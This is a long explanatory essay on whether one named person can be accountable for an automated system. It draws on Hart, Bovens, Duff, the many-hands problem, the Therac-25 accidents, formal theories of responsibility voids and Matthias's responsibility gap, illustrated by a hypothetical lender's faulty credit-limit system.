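# Can one named person be accountable for what a complex automated system does?

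## What it means to be accountable for a system

A person is accountable for conduct when they must explain and justify it to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Accountability is harder to establish when the conduct is that of a complex automated system, meaning software or machinery that acts without a human decision in each case and depends on the work of many people, often in several firms. Organisations and legislators increasingly respond by naming one person in advance as accountable for such a system. Whether one person can really be accountable in this way is a question for moral philosophy, law and the study of public administration, and the same few words have rather different meanings in each field.

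A hypothetical case helps to distinguish the terms. A lender uses an automated system to set customers' credit limits. An outside vendor supplies the model, and a data team inside the lender feeds it customer data. An analyst reviews the 400 cases that the system flags each day. A committee approves the thresholds for raising or lowering limits. The head of lending is the named individual. One weekend, a change in a data feed causes the system to wrongly cut the limits of 12,000 customers, some of whom find out when a shop refuses their card. If the system had flagged every cut, the analyst would have needed thirty days to review them all. On Monday, everyone wants to know who is responsible.

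### Four senses of "responsible"

That question has several meanings, and the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart wrote a short story to separate them in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968). A sea captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. On his last voyage he got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship. Some people thought he was insane, but doctors considered him responsible for his actions. The courts held him responsible for negligence and for the lost lives and property, and he is still morally responsible for the deaths. The captain always maintained that the winter storms were responsible. Karin Boxer examines the story in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*.

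The captain's duty to keep people safe is an example of what Hart called role-responsibility, which covers the duties that come with a place or office. He used "role" loosely, so if two friends on a mountain agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps, each has a role-responsibility. He suspected that a duty counts as a responsibility only when it is fairly complex and demands care over a long period, which excludes a soldier's order to present arms. The head of lending's duties are clearly complex and long-lasting enough to count.

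An assigned role can still be inappropriate. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, propose four tests: the duties should be clear, suit the context, be achievable with the person's capabilities and support, and not conflict with the person's other duties. Their example of an unachievable duty is instant human takeover of a self-driving car. If the head of lending's job description said "Ensure that the system never errs", that duty would be unachievable too. Cane (2016), in *Role Responsibility*, writes that role-responsibility in public institutions rests on authority and power, not on the mental and physical capacities of whoever holds the post. If that also holds for a private lender, the head of lending's role-responsibility depends on what her post empowers her to order.

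The captain attributed causal responsibility to the storms, and machines, omissions and people can have it too. Porter and colleagues deliberately define it broadly, so that anything that is *a* cause, however minor, is causally responsible. Something passes their test if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. Many factors in the lender's weekend could pass: the altered feed, a model that accepted the altered values, thresholds that turned those values into cuts, and the lack of any check that would have held the cuts back. The test identifies contributors but cannot rank them. Porter and colleagues regard causal responsibility as necessary for both moral responsibility and legal liability, so the test narrows down who might deserve criticism, but passing it does not show that anyone does.

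The courts found that the captain had liability-responsibility and its moral counterpart, which concern whether a person is properly subject to sanction or blame. The doctors were judging capacity-responsibility, which consists of the general ability to understand, reason and control oneself. Nobody doubts that the head of lending has these abilities.

Naming her settles only one of the four. The appointment gives her a role-responsibility on the day it takes effect. It may also expose her to sanctions, if a statute or her contract attaches them to the post. But being listed in a register does not make her a cause of the cuts, or establish the facts that would make criticism of her fair. Calling her "a very responsible person" does not settle these matters either. Boxer argues that this phrase, which praises someone for taking her duties seriously, uses a separate sense of the word that Hart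 wrongly filed under roles. How seriously a head of lending takes her duties does not show whether she had a part in what happened, since even a careless one may have been lucky.

### Accountability as a relation

Hart's senses describe how a person relates to an outcome, but not how she relates to the people who want an explanation of it. The usual starting point for that second relationship is a definition of accountability by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I required the property holders of England to render a count of what they possessed, which his agents listed in the Domesday Books. Accounts are now expected in the other direction, by citizens from those in authority. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) complained that the term had become a "dustbin" for good intentions.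 He proposed a narrow meaning, in which an actor has an obligation to explain and justify his or her conduct to a forum, the forum can pose questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

The *actor* can be an individual or an organisation, so the definition doesn't require the lender's account to come from one person. The *forum* is the person or body to which the actor owes the account. It may be the actor's superior or an outside body such as a court. After the weekend, the head of lending could face her chief executive, a financial regulator, a court, the customers and the press at the same time. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes, because such forums want different information and apply different standards. A regulator may care mostly about the lender's checks on its data, and a customer about the refused card.

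The actor must also have a *duty to explain*, formal or informal. A statement the lender chooses to publish, addressed to nobody in particular, is publicity rather than an account. An account includes what was done, what resulted and, after a failure, the reasons. The head of lending would have to explain what happened to the feed and why the lender allowed a system to act on it without a person confirming the cuts.

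The next stage is *questioning*, in which the forum can challenge whether the information is adequate and whether the conduct was legitimate. Someone who delivers a prepared statement must understand it to answer these challenges. The forum then passes *judgment*, which may be favourable. The last stage is *consequences*, though scholars have disagreed about whether it is necessary, and some would count reporting and debate alone as accountability. Bovens holds that consequences must at least be possible, because otherwise the actor is only providing information without commitment. He avoids the word "sanction", partly because an ombudsman with no power to punish can still secure redress. Consequences in his sense range from fines and criminal penalties to resignation or the discomfort of explaining oneself in front of television cameras.

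Two things that often pass for accountability drop out. If the lender published every change of limit on a public website it would be transparent, but no forum would be obliging anyone to explain. If it gave the vendor strict instructions it would be exercising control, but control of that kind operates beforehand, while accountability in Bovens's sense looks back at conduct. (The prospect of a hearing does, of course, affect what people do before one.)

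### Answerable, blameworthy, liable

Having to explain a failure is different from being to blame for it, though public argument after a failure tends to lose this distinction. The philosopher of criminal law Antony Duff illustrates it with a damaged car in *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009). You come home to find your parked car dented, and a driver tells you that he drove into it. You would expect him to explain, and could criticise him for walking off with a shrug, but you would not yet blame him for the damage. He may have swerved to avoid a small boy, which would justify what he did, or his well-maintained steering may have suddenly failed, which would excuse it. You may blame him only if he has no such explanation, or a poor one.

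Answerability means being rightly called on to explain, whether or not one turns out to be at fault. Duff calls the next stage liability, which covers both moral blame and criminal conviction. With automated systems, one often applies without the other, so it is better to have a term for each. Blameworthiness means deserving moral criticism for an outcome because of what one did or failed to do. Liability here means being subject to a legal or material consequence, such as a fine or damages, with or without fault.

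Any one of these could apply to the head of lending without the others. Suppose she had insisted on sound tests of every feed, but the change got through a check that any competent lender would have trusted. The regulator summons her, accepts her explanation and closes the file. She was answerable, but neither blameworthy nor liable.

Suppose instead that her contract cancels her bonus whenever a system in her area harms more than 10,000 customers. She is then liable even if no one asks her to explain or thinks she did anything wrong. Criminal law contains harsher versions of this liability. Duff cites the English offence of being found drunk on a highway, of which a person can be guilty even if police officers carried him there. He considers this unjust because a conviction condemns the person as a wrongdoer. Losing a bonus need not condemn anyone, so one can defend liability without fault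 when the consequence is money and still reject it when the consequence is a criminal record.

Blameworthiness is the hardest of the three to isolate. Suppose she read a clear warning about the feed on Friday, understood it and went home, and the warning never came to light. She deserves criticism, but no forum calls on her and she loses nothing. Duff would object that she still has something to answer for, since he holds that blame requires answerability. That seems right morally, but accountability in Bovens's sense requires an actual call to explain, which she never receives.

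Duff also notes that answerability is strict in ordinary life. If I knock over your vase, I owe you an explanation even if a running child pushed me into it. Some British offences work in a similar way. Under the Food Safety Act 1990, prosecutors need only show that a shopkeeper sold unsafe food, but she can avoid conviction by proving that she took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. An organisation that names someone as accountable for a system may intend only that she must explain any bad outcome, and her explanation may clear her. Treating the naming as an advance promise to take the blame replaces strict answerability with strict liability, which needs a separate argument.

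### The control and knowledge conditions

To clear her, an explanation would have to show that she did not meet at least one of the two conditions philosophers usually give for blame. The control condition requires that she had enough power over the outcome, and the knowledge condition that she was sufficiently aware of what was at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) presents each as necessary and the two together as sufficient. The pair goes back to Aristotle, and Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, places it at the core of Hart's book, as the capacity to grasp the relevant considerations and the capacity to direct one's own behaviour. In Duff's vase example, I am not to blame if the child's push took away my control, or if I opened the door and could not have been expected to know that someone had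 just put the vase behind it.

Control is often taken to mean that the person could have done otherwise. Harry Frankfurt challenged this in 1969 with an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes. Jones is considering an action that Black wants him to perform, and Black will interfere with his deliberation if he wavers. Jones never wavers and acts for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. It seems that Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he still seems responsible. Critics dispute whether the example removes every alternative. Even if it does, it offers little support for blaming the head of lending for the 12,000 cuts, because Jones acted himself, for his own reasons, while she did not cut anyone's limit. If she is responsible, it is because she could have prevented the cuts and failed to, so her responsibility still depends on her having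 been able to make a difference.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four things a person might have to be aware of to be blameworthy: what she is doing, its moral significance, its likely consequences, and the alternatives open to her. In its example, John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he did not know what he was doing. Philosophers disagree about how precisely he must have foreseen the result. Some hold that he must have believed this kind of injury could follow, others that it is enough to have believed someone could get hurt, and many require only that the harm was reasonably foreseeable. The choice matters a great deal for the head of lending, because hardly anyone in her position foresees that a particular feed will change on a particular weekend, but almost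 anyone could foresee that bad data might hurt customers.

Ignorance does not always excuse, either. John may have thrown away the instruction booklet unread, and most philosophers think that ignorance is no defence if the person is to blame for it. Michael Zimmerman argued in 1997 that if John is to blame for his ignorance, it must be because of some earlier act, such as discarding the booklet. But he is to blame for that act only if he knew at the time that it was wrong and what it might lead to. If he did not, we must look for a still earlier act, and unless we find one that he knew to be wrong, he is not to blame for any of it. Zimmerman's opponents reply that this excuses far too many people, including anyone who avoids thinking about whether what she does is right. They think a person can be to blame if she holds the relevant beliefs without attending to them, and some require only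 that she could have become aware.

The two sides would disagree about a named person who never asked how the data team tests its feeds. Zimmerman would want to find a moment when she knew she ought to ask. For the other side, it is enough that she could and should have realized this. Institutions that hold managers to a standard of reasonable conduct have in practice taken the second view. It is hard to see how they could use the first, since it is nearly impossible to prove what a manager was aware of at a given moment in the past.

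### What "meaningfully" adds

A process can have all of Bovens's elements and still hold someone accountable only in form. For example, a regulator could summon the head of lending, question her, condemn her and fine her, although she had no power over the feed and could only repeat what the data team had told her. To be meaningfully accountable, she must also have been able to affect the outcome and be able to give a real account of it.

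The power to change what a system does and the ability to explain it can belong to different people. Someone with the authority to switch the system off could have made a difference, but can't explain what happened if they have no idea what the system does. An internal auditor might be able to explain the whole weekend in detail without ever having had the power to change a threshold.

Requiring that the named person made a difference keeps the judgment in proportion. In what Bovens calls hierarchical accountability, the person at the top answers to the outside world for everything below. The forum then knows whom to summon, which helps when so many people contribute that outsiders cannot tell who did what (the problem of many hands). Bovens objects that the penalty may bear no relation to anything the person did, and he thinks it morally more adequate to judge each official by his or her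 actual contribution. Without that link, naming someone may only provide a person to blame, even one who had little control, a situation the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the moral crumple zone.

A real account needs more than a signature. Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, studied 121 documents about software tools that write and submit program code on their own, comparing the vendors' terms with the controls on the platforms where the code ends up. They point out that a recorded approval establishes that someone with authority approved, but not what that person understood. In the documents they collected, they found no record that a user could rely on to show that he or she had done the checking the terms demand. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it covers what vendors publish rather than what developers do, but its point about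 approvals holds well beyond software. The minutes of the lender's committee would prove that its members approved the thresholds, but would not prove that any of them could have told a regulator how those thresholds would treat a faulty feed. The same goes for the head of lending's name at the top of the file.

Together, the two requirements call for four abilities. The named person must be able to *see* the system, which means learning what it is doing and is likely to do while that knowledge is still useful. She must be able to *shape* it by deciding or changing its design, its data, its thresholds and what the organisation uses it for. She must have the authority, means and time to *halt* it before the harm spreads. She must also be able to *answer for* it by truthfully explaining to a forum what other people and machines did, and by defending her own part under questioning.

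## Many contributors and no responsible person

A shopkeeper who works alone has all four abilities. When a vendor, a data team, an analyst and a committee each do some of the work, the abilities are split among them. Scholars of government encountered this difficulty long before lenders automated their credit limits. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, named it the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it is difficult, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the results.

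Thompson thought that both of the usual responses distort the idea of responsibility. One is to blame whoever is highest in the chain of authority. Bovens's objection to hierarchical accountability applies here, since a chief executive may have had less influence on a data feed than a junior engineer. Thompson also observed that political leaders who announce that they take full responsibility often lose nothing by it. The announcement becomes a ritual and can end an inquiry before anyone finds out what happened lower down.

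The other response is to blame the collective. If that means everyone in it, the analyst who carefully reviewed her 400 cases is as much to blame as whoever changed the feed without telling anybody. If it means only the organisation, none of its members has anything to answer for, and the public learns nothing about whom to trust with the same job again. (Some philosophers treat an organisation as an agent that can itself be responsible, which is a more careful proposal than blaming "the system".)

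Thompson defended personal responsibility instead. On this view, a person is responsible for an outcome insofar as her acts or omissions were a cause of it and she did not act under compulsion or in ignorance. "The others would have approved it anyway" is an excuse about causation, "I had orders" is about compulsion, and "nobody told me" is about ignorance. Thompson examines when such excuses should be accepted. The causal excuse is weaker than it sounds, because it shows only that a person's vote did not decide the outcome, and the vote may still have contributed to it.

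He later argued that the search for responsible individuals is less hopeless than it first appears, as long as we specify the criteria carefully. Describing the outcome more precisely also helps. "Some customers suffered from bad data" would probably have been true whoever ran the lender. But "Twelve thousand customers lost credit over a weekend when nobody was watching the feed" depends on a decision about weekend staffing that somebody made or failed to make.

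### Nissenbaum's barriers and the Therac-25

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed Thompson's problem as one of four barriers to accountability in computing. The second is "bugs", which developers dismiss as an unavoidable part of software. The third is the use of the computer as a scapegoat, when people blame it as if it were a moral actor. The fourth is ownership without liability, where firms claim property rights in their software but deny responsibility for what it does.

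Her central case was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between 1985 and 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, and three died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in 1993. In one, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, the operator typed the code for X-rays when she wanted electrons, and quickly corrected it. The software registered only part of the correction, so the machine fired with a dangerous combination of settings. The screen displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. Operators saw such messages so often that they were used to pressing a key to proceed. She did so, and the patient received a second overdose. She could not hear or see him because the intercom was broken and someone had unplugged the video monitor.

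An earlier model, the Therac-20, had a similar software fault, but its independent hardware interlocks kept the fault from hurting anyone. AECL left those interlocks out of the Therac-25, relied on software instead, and assured hospitals that the machine could not overdose a patient. By the causal responsibility test in the lender's case, the programmer, the engineers who dropped the interlocks, the managers who accepted the testing, the hospital and the operator all contributed, and each could blame someone else.

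Individuals could still be to blame. Removing a physical safeguard and then telling users that an overdose was impossible are identifiable acts, and a forum could ask who decided on them and what those people knew. Computing made these acts harder to trace. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the search for the cause of a computer-related disaster usually leads in many directions. One of Nissenbaum's remedies was strict liability for software producers, which would compensate victims before anyone settled who was at fault.

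Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, argued in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) that the four barriers still stand in the way of accountability for data-driven systems. Bugs may even have become an easier excuse. An investigator could find the faulty routine that the Therac-25's programmer had written. When a statistical model misjudges a customer, there may be no such routine to find, and its developers can reply that every such model gets some cases wrong.

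### Hidden or absent

"Nobody can say who is responsible" can mean that a responsible person exists but cannot be found, or that there is no such person. In *Moral Responsibility and Mechanism Design*, Van Hees addresses the first case. He assumes that certain individuals are responsible, but that investigators lack information and would need too many resources to gather it. The task is then to design a procedure that gets people to reveal the truth. If an engineer at the lender altered the feed carelessly and the log has vanished, she is to blame even if nobody ever discovers it. Naming a head of lending in advance can help investigators identify the responsible person, because someone then has a duty to keep the logs and to ask questions while people still remember.

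A responsibility void is an outcome that a group's decision led to but for which no single member is responsible. Better logs cannot help identify the responsible person in such a case, because there isn't one. The philosopher Philip Pettit claimed in 2007 that voids occur. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, describe this as a problem of "no hands" and consider his conclusion too quick. If Pettit is right, appointing a head of lending cannot make her blameworthy for an outcome in a void. It can only make her liable for it or oblige her to explain it.

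On 6 March 1987 a ferry sank in the English Channel and nearly two hundred people drowned. The official inquiry found that the company's checking and management were extremely sloppy, but the courts did not find any individual seriously enough at fault for a penalty that seemed to fit. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, uses this example from Pettit to argue that the problem is often a mismatch, in which several people are responsible for something but their combined responsibility seems less than the harm calls for. He adds that this doesn't require many people, since a committee of three can produce it.

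### Degrees of responsibility

We need a way to measure individual shares of responsibility before we can say that they fall short of the whole. The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed one in 2004. Under their measure, a voter's degree of responsibility for a result is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other votes that must change before the voter's own vote becomes decisive.

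Suppose eleven people vote 11–0 to release a system that turns out to be harmful. No single vote was decisive, but if five supporters had switched, the result would have been 6–5, and any one of the remaining six could have reversed it. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In an 8–3 vote, two supporters would have to switch, so k is 2 and each supporter's degree is 1/3. In a 6–5 vote, each supporter is already decisive, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. Anyone who voted against the release has a degree of 0.

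These numbers are not shares of a fixed total. The degrees of the six supporters in the 6–5 vote sum to 6, while the degrees in the unanimous vote sum to 11/6. One person's full responsibility does not reduce anyone else's, so a named individual cannot defend herself merely by showing that others were fully responsible too. Unfortunately, the measure also lets a supporter of a dubious release lower her own degree by persuading doubters to join her. People on unanimous committees may well feel less responsible, but that is a bad reason to excuse them.

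At the lender, the measure depends on how the checks combine, not on the managers' seniority. If all three managers stayed silent and any one objection would have stopped the cuts, each manager scores 1. If stopping the cuts took two objections, each scores 1/2, because another manager would also have had to object.

A person's degree of responsibility doesn't depend on what she knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore defined a separate degree of blame, which averages her degree of responsibility over the situations she considered possible. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

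### A committee that releases what most of it would reject

Votes become harder to interpret when a committee votes on reasons instead of on the action itself. Suppose three people at the lender must decide whether to release a new version of the system. Under the rules, the release goes ahead if and only if a majority finds the model safe and a majority finds the data valid.

| Member | Is the model safe? | Are the data valid? | Should we release? |
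|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brown | Yes | No | No |
| Clark | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 2–1 |

The committee releases the system although two of its three members think it should not, which is an example of the discursive dilemma. A direct vote would have blocked the release, but the committee would then have struggled to explain why it rejected a system that majorities considered safe and based on valid data.

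Adams wanted the release, so he can hardly complain if people blame him for it. The example would be a candidate for a void if all the members opposed the result, but this can't happen with only two premises. If three people each reject at least one of the two, at least one premise gets two rejections and fails. It can happen with three premises. In Pettit's version, which Da Silva recounts, a three-member committee of an employee-owned firm must decide whether to cut pay to finance safety measures. The pay cut passes if each of three issues wins a majority. Each member rejects a different issue, so all three oppose the pay cut and can point to their votes to show it, but every issue wins by two votes to one and the pay cut passes.

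Braham and van Hees (2018), in *Voids or Fragmentation*, deny that this is a void. On their account, a person is responsible for an outcome if she can act as a moral agent, her conduct contributed causally to the outcome, and she had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute. Brown's vote that the model was safe was decisive, and she could have blocked the release by voting, contrary to her belief, that it was unsafe. The void appears only if one holds that voting against one's beliefs is never a reasonable option, so they call it a normative void.

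Their reply works better for some committees than for others. Here, one reason against voting insincerely is that other teams may rely on Brown's safety vote as a finding, and a false finding could mislead them about a different product. But she could also have told the others how the two majorities would combine, or asked for a direct vote on release. If she noticed the problem and said nothing, voting sincerely does not clear her of responsibility.

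Braham and van Hees are more willing to accept voids outside committees. Suppose two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. There are two equally likely places, and they go to different ones. Neither had an option that made missing each other less probable, so neither is responsible for it. Something similar could happen to the lender if the data team had to choose between sending amounts in pounds or pence, and the vendor independently had to choose which to expect. In practice, though, one team could have called the other, so whether this is a void depends on what counts as one of a person's options.

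### The dictatorship result

Responsibility can also fragment, which means that different people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. The release committee is an example, if one treats the pair of findings as its outcome. Brown is responsible for the finding that the model is safe but not for the finding that the data are valid, which she opposed. For Clark it is the reverse, and Adams is responsible for both. Braham and van Hees proved that, in a large class of procedures, only a dictatorship can rule out both voids and fragmentation. The procedure may be a single vote, a chain of separate decisions or some mixture, and their result rests on the following assumptions:

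- A finite number of people each choose from a finite list of options. A fixed rule turns every combination of choices into one of at least three possible outcomes.
- Everyone is a capable agent who knows the relevant facts about the decision, attaches probabilities to what the others will do, and has only reasonable options.
- Any set of possible outcomes, short of all of them, counts as a feature. "Either a pilot or a full release" is a feature of both a pilot and a full release.
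- A person is responsible for a feature if her choice was a cause of it, by the same test that Porter and colleagues use, and another of her options had a higher probability of not contributing to it.
- An option that makes a person most likely to contribute to a feature also makes her least likely to contribute to its absence.

They admit it may be hard to establish exactly when the last assumption holds. They then define three properties. A procedure is *complete* if it can never produce a void, so that every feature of every outcome has at least one responsible person. It is *uniform* if responsibility can never fragment, so that everyone who is responsible for anything is responsible for the same features. It is *dictatorial* if one person can, for each possible outcome, choose an option that secures it whatever the others do. They prove that every complete and uniform procedure is dictatorial.

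In their proof, Braham and van Hees consider the smallest group that can force some outcome. By supposing that its members work toward different outcomes, they show that the group can have only one member. Two people cannot each have the power to force a different outcome, because they might use it at the same time. So the same person can force every outcome.

The theorem requires at least three possible outcomes. In an ordinary majority vote between releasing and not releasing, everyone on the winning side is responsible for the single feature at issue, provided they thought their votes had some chance of counting, and there is no void, fragmentation or dictator. But real decisions rarely stay that simple. The theorem applies again once a pilot or a delay is also an option, or once a forum asks who is responsible for the finding on safety and who for the finding on data. Even then, it shows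 only that some possible combination of choices leads to a void or to fragmentation, not how often this will happen.

Suppose the lender wants the head of lending to be the only person responsible for every feature of the outcome, however things turn out. That arrangement would have no voids and no fragmentation, so it would require a dictator, someone who can force the outcome. The dictator would have to be her, because anyone else who forced an outcome would also be responsible for it. Her appointment does not give her that power, since she cannot force a good outcome if the vendor controls the model and the data team controls the feed.

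Braham and van Hees think an organisation should prevent voids and accept fragmentation rather than appoint a dictator, even though fragmentation makes it harder for outsiders to see who is responsible for what and invites disputes about who deserves more blame. It can also make people responsible for outcomes that go against what they value. On their account, people in Florida who voted for Ralph Nader in the American presidential election of 2000 share responsibility for George W. Bush's victory, because a vote for Al Gore would have been less likely to contribute to it. Brown, who helped to release a system she wanted to hold back, is in a similar position. If the lender follows their advice, it can still ask the head of lending to explain the whole outcome, because the theorem concerns who can fairly be blamed or praised, not who must give the account. But a forum that wants to apportion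 blame will have to look at other people too.

Real organisations depart from the assumptions in several ways, some of which create more voids. People often do not know how a decision works or what others have done, and if each holds a false but justified belief about these things, the result may be what Braham and van Hees call an epistemic void. Some of their options may be unreasonable, such as resigning over every doubtful threshold. An automated system may also behave in ways that no combination of human choices fixes in advance, in which case nobody can force an outcome and there can't be a dictator.

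Real organisations also differ from the model in other ways that make responsibility voids less of a concern. Braham and van Hees deliberately leave out formal roles and people's influence on each other, both of which give a manager ways to affect an outcome besides her own vote. Many of the features their model counts are morally trivial, and a void that concerns only those would not matter, although they point out that their proof does not need every feature. Organisations can also change their procedures after a failure, whereas the model's rules are fixed.

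### Whether a veto is enough

To be responsible for a harm, a person may need only the power to prevent it, not a dictator's power to force any outcome. A head of lending, for example, might be able to block any new threshold but not introduce one. Naumov and Tao (2025) analyse such powers in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*. They hold a person responsible for an outcome if at some point she had a strategy that would have prevented it no matter what the others did. In the American colonies, an assembly passed bills and the English king could veto them, as could a governor he appointed in most colonies. Each of them could stop a law, though none could make one alone, so by this definition all of them were responsible when a harmful bill became law.

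On this view, a veto is enough to meet the control condition for a harm that its holder let through. The head of lending could not excuse herself by pointing out that the committee had proposed the threshold. To be responsible, she would still need to have known enough about the threshold, and she would share responsibility with everyone else who had a veto. But a veto covers only what comes before its holder for approval. No one asked her to approve the change in the feed, so a veto over thresholds would not have helped her that weekend. She would have needed the power to stop a system that was already running.

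Whether anyone is responsible can depend on how an organisation arranges that power. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) discusses clemency for prisoners on death row. In many American states, both a board and the governor must support a petition before the prisoner is spared. Suppose that both refuse and the prisoner later proves to have been innocent. By the paper's definition, neither is responsible, because neither could have guaranteed his survival if the other refused. This holds even when the board decides first, as is usual, because the governor cannot overrule the board's refusal. A lender that requires two managers to agree before anyone may switch off a system has the same arrangement. If either manager could switch it off alone, both would be responsible when neither did.

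Whether there is a void in such cases depends heavily on how "void" is defined. The table applies three definitions. The result for Braham and van Hees assumes that every option was reasonable and that nobody was certain the others would make her choice irrelevant.

| Case | Could have guaranteed prevention | Had an option less likely to contribute | Chockler and Halpern's degree |
|---|---|---|---|
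| Eleven people vote 11–0 for a harmful release | Nobody | All eleven | 1/6 each |
| The three-member committee releases the system | Nobody | All three | 1 each |
| Board and governor both refuse clemency | Nobody | Both | 1/2 each |
| Two managers with vetoes both let a harmful change pass | Both | Both | 1 each |

Requiring that a person could have guaranteed prevention seems too strict as a general test of blame. Under that test, no member of a committee of three or more, voting simultaneously by simple majority, would ever be responsible for the result. Jiang and Naumov acknowledge that one can argue for holding both the board and the governor responsible, because each took an action that ensured the prisoner's death. The test is better suited to identifying the people who could have prevented a harm without anyone's help, which is useful to know when choosing whom to name.

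If the organisation wants that person to be the only one responsible, someone must again have the power of a dictator. Naumov and Tao consider procedures in which people act one after another and everyone knows what has happened so far. They prove that if no outcome ever has two responsible people, the procedure must be an "elected dictatorship", in which every path reaches a point where one person can choose any of the results. With only two participants, one of them must have that power from the start. However, an elected dictatorship can still produce outcomes for which two participants are responsible. The United States Congress can block any bill, and can also pass any bill by overriding the president's veto, so in this model it is a dictator. Yet when the president vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure, because the president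 could have signed it.

A dictator in this sense can have quite limited power. Jiang and Naumov imagine a dance team consisting of Ann, Bob and Charles. The rules require a woman and a man to wear costumes of the same colour, and each dancer has a red, a white and a blue one. If they choose independently and all turn up in different colours, no one is responsible, because no one could have guaranteed a match. If Bob and Charles choose first and Ann chooses last, knowing what they picked, she can always match one of them or clash with both. She alone is then responsible if the team is disqualified. She only needs to see their choices in time and be able to put things right whatever they chose; she does not need to control those choices. The head of lending would likewise need to do a final review of every cut before it took effect, with the authority to reverse it.

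### Responsibility for the void

Few organisations can arrange for one person to have the last word on everything. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, follow another approach, which is to ask who could have prevented the void. They return to the definition of responsibility as the power to guarantee prevention. (They call a void a responsibility gap, a term that other writers use for harms done through machines.)

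Two factories, A and B, stand on a river. Each has 20 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg will kill the fish. A decides first whether to pollute, and B knows what A decided. If A holds back and B pollutes, B is responsible, because B could have saved the fish. If A pollutes, the fish die whatever B does, so B is not responsible. A is not responsible either, because B might have killed them anyway. This leaves a responsibility void, where nobody is responsible for the deaths. A could have prevented the void by holding back, because B would then have been responsible for any deaths. A therefore has second-order responsibility, which is responsibility for the void rather than for the harm itself.

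Adding a third factory, C, which holds another 20 kg and decides last, introduces a third order of responsibility. If A holds back and B pollutes, B has second-order responsibility. If A pollutes, nobody has first-order or second-order responsibility, but A has third-order responsibility, because holding back would have guaranteed that someone was responsible at a lower order. Jiang and Naumov prove that if n parties each act once in a fixed order, and at least one combination of their actions would have avoided the harm, then whenever the harm occurs, at least one party is responsible at some order no higher than n.

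The usual alternative is to hold a group responsible. If B and C pollute but A does not, the smallest group that could have saved the fish is B and C together, and each can blame the other. Second-order responsibility falls on B alone, which makes it attractive to anyone who wants to hold an individual accountable.

The factory example also shows how artificial these voids can be. Most people would blame A for dumping enough poison to kill every fish in the river, without appealing to second-order responsibility. A is also responsible under Braham and van Hees's test, since its pollution was sufficient for the deaths and holding back would have contributed nothing to them. Higher-order responsibility is more convincing when the harm comes from a failure to assign a task. Jiang and Naumov describe a conference paper that no one reviews. If a programme committee member was assigned the review,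 that member is responsible, and if no one was, the chair is responsible for not assigning it. If the chair fell ill and no one appointed a replacement, even this second-order responsibility is missing.

This seems the most natural way to understand many appointments of a named individual. The head of lending may not have been able to prevent every bad feed, but she could have made sure that someone was assigned to check feeds at weekends. If nobody was, she can be to blame for that even if she is not to blame for the cuts. The penalty should reflect this difference, because leaving a post unfilled is less serious than foreseeing the cuts and letting them happen. How serious it is depends on whether she should have realised that the post mattered.

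Organisations cannot easily check in advance whether a given order of responsibility will be enough. Jiang and Naumov show that the general problem is very hard to compute and gets harder with each added order. Thirty yes-or-no decisions already have more than a billion combinations. The theorem also assumes that everyone acts once, in a known sequence, and sees all earlier actions, which is rarely true when a vendor, a data team and a committee work in parallel.

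The theorem also assumes that each party in the sequence can bear responsibility. In their companion paper, Jiang and Naumov suggest that, for now, responsibility for what an artificial agent does should probably pass to its owners and manufacturers. If a system that learned its behaviour from data makes the final decision, the theorem can assign responsibility to the system itself. Someone then has to show that its owner or manufacturer had enough control and knowledge to deserve the blame.

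## Learning machines and the responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that the people who make and use machines that go on learning after their release have too little control over them to deserve blame for what the machines do. He called the result a responsibility gap. It arises when an automated system does harm for which blame seems due but no person seems to deserve it. Unlike the voids that arise from the way a committee's votes combine, this gap comes from the way the machine works.

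### Matthias's argument

Matthias thinks we know whom to hold responsible for what ordinary machines do. The manufacturer specifies what a machine will do in normal use, usually in a manual, and this gives the operator control over it. If a man burns down his house with a candle that burned as candles do, he is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to explode. For some accidents, no one is responsible and society bears the loss. When a technician on Earth steers a vehicle through a sandstorm on Mars, and radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive, we do not blame her if it falls into a hole.

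In a variant of this case, the vehicle steers itself and learns. It stores images of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how difficult each stretch was, and avoids ground that resembles the difficult stretches. It then drives into a hole, though the operator never sent it there. The programmer can reply that her method was sound, that she implemented it correctly, and that the vehicle acted on data it had gathered on Mars. Although the vehicle worked as specified, no one could have predicted from the specification where it would drive.

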